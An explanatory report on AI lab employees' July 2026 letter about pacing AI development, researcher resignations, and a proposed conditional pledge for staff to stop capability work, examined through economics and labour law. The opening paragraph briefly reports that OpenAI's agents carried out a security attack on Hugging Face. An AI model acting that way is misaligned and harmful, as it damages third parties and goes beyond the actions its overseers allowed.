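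The attack on Hugging Face makes it even harder to say what the letter caused. On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". At least one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, gave the attack as a reason for signing. The attack could therefore have prompted both the signatures and the executives' new caution, without the letter influencing the executives.

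*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the employees' concerns, but the security incidents are a better explanation. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and both companies announced that they were pausing some evaluations when they disclosed their incidents. Whatever OpenAI paused, the pause was brief. On 28 August, a month after the letter, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

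The executives' September statements came after the letter too. Amodei gave faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his two reasons for slowing down. Rivals may have found it easier to endorse his plan because their own senior researchers had already signed something similar. But Elon Musk endorsed it just as quickly, even though his lab, xAI, was the one missing from the letter.

The US government, which the signatories were addressing, has done the least. In early September it persuaded the G20 countries to support guidelines for lighter AI regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The later White House accord and the dialogue with China didn't commit the government to developing tools for pacing.

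The letter can be encouraging even if it had very little effect. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became more optimistic largely because of it. Mowshowitz attributes such changes of mind partly to the letter's effects and partly to learning how many people were willing to sign. The second reason has better support, since before July nobody could be sure that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would sign the same request.

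### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed the letter as Anthropic employees. Six weeks later, they made very different choices.

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and said that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of keeping their heads down.

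Signing a letter costs nothing, but Coxon gave up shares when he resigned. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep. He still had shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if the industry slowed down. The sacrifice makes financial self-interest an unlikely motive, but it doesn't prove he was sincere, because a resignation can also bring fame.

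What a rival lab should conclude is less clear. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, though he expected competition to force companies to cut corners. He had also written that Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first". If OpenAI's executives believed him, they should have become less confident that Anthropic would hold back. A believable warning can therefore make an assurance game harder to solve, at least until the company responds.

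Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks added, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

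The computer scientist Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Hubinger gave up no shares, but he criticised his own employer's readiness while it prepared to go public. He also still had access to Anthropic's work, so the company couldn't dismiss him as someone who had left after four months.

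Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), although he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets (Gizmodo, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the posts' reach to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written. Many outsiders had heard that AI researchers feared their own work, but now they could watch the researchers say so to one another. Coxon's colleagues were probably only part of the reason, because the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him minutes before his first post and the summer's hacks had already alarmed people.

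Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He had published his plan for pacing the day before, only four days after Coxon resigned. He had probably begun work on it before the resignation, because the plan had several parts and rival executives endorsed it the day it was published. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development the day after Coxon's posts, but he was already working on one.

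### Is it better to leave or to stay?

The argument for leaving is that good researchers help a lab go faster, so someone who thinks the race is reckless can quit to stop contributing to it. They can also speak more freely and set an example. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a trap in which everyone sees the danger but carries on because a less worried competitor would otherwise take the lead. Leaving avoids this trap. An employee can always use that reasoning to justify staying another year, especially with shares about to vest.

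On the other hand, a large lab can usually replace one researcher, perhaps with someone who worries less. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain.

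A lab could lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers think it is going too fast, and 20 of those 30 resign. The critics' share of the staff falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the lab then fills the vacancies with people who have no such worries, the share falls to 10%. The remaining critics will find it harder to win an internal argument, and fewer of them will be around to notice if the lab breaks a promise.

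Hirschman also argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. Researchers can threaten to resign over a particular decision only while they still work at a lab.

Whether to stay or leave should depend partly on the job. Coxon was making models more capable, so his departure directly removed some of the work he objected to. Hubinger works on alignment, and if he left, Anthropic might build the same models with less understanding of them. Hubinger therefore has a stronger case for staying than Coxon did, provided that Anthropic listens to its safety researchers when they ask it to wait.

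### When staff protests have worked

The industry's most successful staff letter so far was about who ran OpenAI, not about slowing AI development. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days.

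Those employees could have quit together and lost little by it. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many of the same people would be acting against their financial interests if they signed a letter demanding a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* contained no threat, and its signatories were trying to influence a government that doesn't depend on their work.

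A much smaller group made progress with narrower demands. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways of reporting risks, and not to punish people who go public when other channels fail.

OpenAI had already begun to release former staff from such contracts after press reports in May, so the letter didn't cause that change. But California's SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and protected some employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter may have helped pass that law, along with much other lobbying. Changes like these also make speaking out less risky. Under OpenAI's old exit contracts, a former employee in Coxon's position might have had to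 choose between criticising the company and keeping shares in it.

The closest precedent for restraint is the 2018 employee protest against Project Maven, Google's contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

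Google's employees had asked for something the company could do alone, and they got it. This changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

Employees at rival companies can try to prevent this kind of substitution. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then asked their own companies to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. While Anthropic is holding back its latest model, they could similarly ask their employers not to use the delay to get ahead.

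## Could a conditional pledge to stop work succeed?

The July letter did not commit its signatories to any action. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong two months earlier, proposes a conditional pledge for lab employees. If at least N employees at every frontier lab signed, all of them would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months. The post does not specify N or K.

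Signers could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave. They could also walk out against company rules, or come to the office and refuse to do anything except safety work.

### From a survey to a walkout

The organisers would first survey lab employees, asking whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why not. If some version had enough support, they would build a secure website to collect signatures. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The site would keep the names secret and publish only a tally for each lab, under labels such as "Org A". Once all seven labs on the author's list (the five leading American ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had reached N, the site would publish the names and the stoppage would begin. Until then, signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and anyone who left their lab would be expected to withdraw.

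The labels would only partly hide the labs' identities. Anthropic's staff supplied almost half of the July letter's signatures, so most people could guess which lab had the highest tally. But if one lab were stuck at four signatures, supporters couldn't tell whether it was xAI or DeepSeek, so they wouldn't know where to campaign.

The author thinks the tallies would be useful even if the stoppage never happened. A thousand people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than a thousand names on an open letter. If hardly anyone signed, governments would have less reason to trust the industry to regulate itself. The second inference is weaker, because a low tally could also mean that employees didn't trust the website.

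### Has anyone tried it?

Nobody appears to have run the survey or built the site by early December 2026. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. The survey would probably need ethics board approval, which would mean partnering with a university or research institute.

Other campaigns have used parts of the idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has invited the public to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people sign up. That pledge is conditional, but it commits each person to only a day or two. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked people to walk out on 20 October, with support from groups such as the Women's March and National Nurses United. It was open to everyone and had no threshold.

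The most organised effort inside a frontier lab is a union campaign at Google DeepMind in London. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members there, 98% backed the campaign, Computer Weekly reports. On 12 November the union and Unite asked a government committee to order a ballot covering about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The campaigners mainly object to military contracts, and they want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right could later cover automated research, but the pledge's main attraction is that people at rival labs would stop at the same time, and a union at one company can't arrange that.

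### Why a threshold helps

Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use it, collecting backers' money only if a project reaches its target. The pledge removes the worst outcome in the assurance game, which is cooperating alone, because those who sign stop work only if the others sign too. Someone who wants a joint stoppage can therefore sign even if they doubt the others will.

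However, a researcher who expects the pledge to fail also has no reason to sign it, and even a small risk or nuisance would put them off, so if everyone expects failure, nobody signs. As a remedy, the economist Tabarrok (1998) proposed in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* that signers be paid if the threshold is missed.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives a simple example. Ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $800, so each has to contribute $80. If the project falls short, the organiser refunds everyone who contributed and pays them a $5 bonus. If the other nine contribute, the tenth person gains $20 by joining them and nothing by refusing, because the project then fails. If some of the others refuse, the tenth person gains $5 by contributing. Contributing is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy.

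The idea has some experimental support. Cato Unbound cites a 2017 experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) tried similar payments in the laboratory and in a pilot project that raised money for farmers to manage their land differently.

It would be hard to use for a walkout, though. A crowdfunding site can hold a backer's $80 until the deadline, but nobody can hold three months of a researcher's work in advance, so an employee could sign in the hope of a bonus and then keep working if the pledge took effect. The example also depends on the project needing all ten people. If a pledge needs 100 signatures and already has 130, it will take effect whether or not another employee signs.

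The organiser would also have to guess how large a bonus to offer. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts usually can't raise much money because it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. Lab employees would also vary widely in how large a bonus they needed. If a leaked name would cost someone shares worth $1 million, a 5% chance of a leak is an expected loss of $50,000, so a $5,000 bonus wouldn't change their mind.

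Donors might do better to pay people who actually stop work, as unions have long done with strike funds. If 100 people at each of five labs stopped for three months, replacing their salaries would cost $50 million, assuming each earned $400,000 a year. A fund would ease some of their fear of losing income, but it would cost far more if it also had to compensate them for lost shares.

### Why requiring every lab is costly

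The pledge takes effect only if at least N people at every lab sign it. This protects signers, but it also lets the staff of any one lab block the pledge. If each lab independently has an 80% chance of reaching N, a group of seven labs would all reach it 21% of the time, and a group of five 33% of the time. For seven labs to have a 50% chance of all reaching N, each would need a chance of about 91%.

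The next table shows these chances alongside the time each group of labs could gain, based on the earlier estimates of how far behind the other labs are. The figures apply if a stoppage halts all capability research at the labs in the group and lasts until the fastest outsider catches up.

| Labs that must reach N | Chance that all do | Fastest lab left out | Months gained if they do | Average months gained |
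|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 64% | Google DeepMind and Meta | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Those two, Google DeepMind and Meta | 41% | xAI | 2 | 0.8 |
| The five leading American labs | 33% | Moonshot AI | 3 | 1.0 |
| The seven in the proposal | 21% | Moonshot AI | 3 | 0.6 |
| Those seven and Moonshot AI | 17% | Amazon | 6 | 1.0 |

The proposal's own list does worst, because including Alibaba and DeepSeek adds two more labs that could block the pledge without gaining any extra time. Adding Moonshot makes up for this only if its employees are as likely to reach N as Anthropic's. If each of the three Chinese labs had a 20% chance of reaching N, the chance that all eight labs would do so would be about 0.3%.

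The labs' chances probably aren't independent. A frightening accident could push many employees to sign at once, and rising tallies at some labs could encourage employees at slower ones. An existing pledge could be useful in a crisis, when nobody would have time to draft one.

Support for a pledge might be uneven across labs. If one in five of the first-day signatories of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, were willing to stop work, that would be about 107 people at Anthropic, 66 at OpenAI, 38 at Google and 12 at Meta. If the pledge required 50 people at each lab (N = 50), only Anthropic and OpenAI would qualify. All four would qualify at N = 10, but ten people stopping work would hardly slow a lab with thousands of employees.

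A fixed number also treats labs of different sizes unfairly. A hundred people would be about 1% of Google DeepMind's employees on LinkedIn, but a much larger share of DeepSeek's. Asking for the same share of research staff at each lab would make more sense, although the organisers would need to know how many researchers each lab had.

### Would the labs notice?

One commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. Cotra's square-root formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If half of a lab's researchers left and the rest kept all of its chips, algorithmic progress would fall to √0.5, or 71%, of its old rate. If algorithms supply half of overall progress, the total would fall by only 15%. After three months, the lab would be about two weeks behind where it would have been.

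That may understate the effect, because the formula treats researchers as interchangeable. A few dozen people who know how to run a lab's largest training job could delay it longer than hundreds of other researchers could. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it hasn't had layoffs in years. Recruiting and training replacements could easily take longer than a three-month stoppage.

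Automation could weaken the pledge or strengthen it. Suppose AI supplies nine tenths of a lab's research labour and can do the same work as people. If half the people leave, the lab loses 5% of its labour and about 2.5% of its algorithmic progress. But if people still have to do steps that AI can't, and those steps set the pace of research, losing half the people halves that pace. METR's November assessment suggests that some such steps remain.

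Researchers may not keep their leverage for long. The pledge's author agreed in May that they may be losing their chance to have a major impact. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI has already eroded the power of tech workers in general. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want a union now, before the company can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

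Automation could also make employees bolder. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, model workers who train the AI systems that will replace them. Dismissal is a weaker threat to these workers because their jobs are ending anyway. They cite Meta, where more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against software that recorded their keystrokes and screens as training data. Meta had scaled the programme back by June. A researcher who expects to be redundant in a year loses less pay by walking out today than one who expects a long career. But shares give researchers a reason to stay, since they could be worth far more if the lab wins the race.

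### Would signers keep their word?

Even sincere signers may change their minds when it is time to act. The Free State Project, which began in 2001, asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had made the same promise. It reached that number in February 2016, and signers then had five years to move. By 2022, only about 6,200 participants had moved. Moving to another state is a bigger step than taking three months off work, but a walkout would need most of its signers to act in the same week.

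The right to withdraw could make this worse. When the tallies showed that the stoppage was close, nervous signers would drop out. The organisers could add a second stage in which signers had two days to confirm before the site published any names. The stoppage would go ahead only if N people at each lab confirmed. This would make success less likely, but it would protect people from walking out with far fewer colleagues than they expected.

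Employees who didn't sign the pledge would keep working, and managers could give them the signers' work the same day. A walkout would include only willing participants, whereas *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that when a company itself pauses, angry employees may secretly continue capability work inside it. The post recommends giving employees early warning, other projects or years of paid time off.

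### What signing could cost

The website would have to keep a list of signers, which employers would want to see, and the author found no way to verify a work email address without some risk. An outside notary could check employment documents instead. This would avoid using the company's mail system, but the notary would then have the names. The worst outcome for signers would be a leak before the pledge reached its threshold, because they would face their managers without enough other signers to protect them.

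For many employees, the largest financial loss would be their unvested shares. *What if AI safety employees unionised* doubts that a large fraction of lab employees would give theirs up. The pledge doesn't ask anyone to resign, so signers would keep their shares unless the company dismissed them or paused vesting while they were away.

Immigrants would risk more. According to a figure cited by the pledge's author, about two thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. US immigration rules don't treat joining a strike as a breach of H-1B status, so the danger is dismissal. A strike fund can't replace a visa, but a sympathetic company could promise in advance to hire and sponsor signers for safety work.

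Employees in China would take the greatest risk. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, and the author expects that people there could face government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. Leaving them out of the pledge would be fairer to them, but Moonshot could then continue the work.

A failed pledge could also leave the labs with fewer employees willing to object next time. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* predicted that if managers came to see safety-minded people as wanting to slow the company down, hiring teams would start to filter them out.

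### What labour law protects

American employees have some legal protection when they act together, even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven non-union machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

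The pledge would fit this protection badly because the act protects people acting in their interests as employees. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, refused to protect nurses who had reported dangerous heat in a care home, because they were worried about their patients. Researchers who stop work to prevent a catastrophe for humanity might also be refused protection. They would have a better case if they were protesting against the automation of their own jobs.

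The political aim would also count against them. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) protects workers who appeal to politicians over issues that affect them as employees. But in 2008 the board's general counsel advised that employers may apply ordinary attendance rules to people who leave work for political advocacy. The pledge is partly meant to make governments act, and a lab can't meet that demand to end the walkout.

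Legal protection also depends on the kind of stoppage. The law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work, draw their pay and refuse part of their duties. A pledge to come in and do only safety work may therefore be the easiest version to punish, even though it sounds the most moderate. A full walkout is safer, but a company may permanently replace strikers unless the dispute is about its own illegal conduct. It then only has to offer the replaced strikers suitable jobs as these become vacant. The act also excludes supervisors and managers, so it doesn't protect many of the senior people whose absence a lab would notice most.

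The protection could shrink further. The board now has a Republican majority and enough members to issue decisions, and it may reconsider several of its precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. Anyone planning a walkout would need legal advice, probably from a different lawyer in each country.

In Britain, a lawful strike needs a union, a ballot and a dispute with the workers' own employer, and sympathy strikes are illegal. DeepMind staff who walked out because people at six other labs had signed the pledge would probably have no protection from dismissal. Union recognition alone wouldn't solve this. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which technologies they work on.

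Speaking in public is also risky. Some DeepMind contracts forbid employees from ever criticising the company. Google says it doesn't enforce this against former employees and has changed new recruits' contracts, but researchers want the old agreements changed too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

### What staff can do that companies can't

A pledge to stop work could restrain a lab even if its chief executive refuses to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg can't make Meta's researchers come to work, even though he can ignore its shareholders. *Unions for AI safety?* points out that workers who organise across companies and countries could coordinate strikes at several labs at once. Such strikes would need support among the researchers at every lab, and the July letter received very little at xAI.

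Employees also have more freedom than companies under antitrust law. The Clayton Act of 1914 states that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court protected unions that act in their own interest and don't combine with non-labour groups. A joint refusal to work therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a joint promise by companies not to develop models.

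The protection would be weaker if executives took part. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a New York electricians' union broke the antitrust laws by working with local employers to keep out competitors' equipment. If Dario Amodei signed the pledge, or Anthropic paid its staff while they were out, a plaintiff could argue that the companies were using their employees to arrange a slowdown. The July letter welcomed founders and chief scientists, but a pledge should exclude them. Courts have also not tested whether the labour exemption covers a stoppage meant to limit a product rather than to improve anyone's job.

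### The mirror life precedent

The pledge's author took inspiration from a group of biologists. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to eat it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of these risks in the journal *Science* and recommended that nobody create such an organism. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards making one and stopped.

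Their example shows that researchers will sometimes give up exciting work because of a danger they can't rule out. But the biologists gave up much less than AI lab employees would. Mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, no company was selling them, and no rival was six weeks behind. Adamala ran her own laboratory and could move to another project without losing her job. The biologists also didn't need a threshold, since stopping alone put none of them at a serious disadvantage.

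An older case, closer to a stoppage of K months, began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions, and most of the work then resumed. Berg's group had called for that conference in the same letter, so the delay had a clear purpose. The LessWrong proposal sets no such task for the K months, and signers would return to the same race unless governments or the labs acted during that time.
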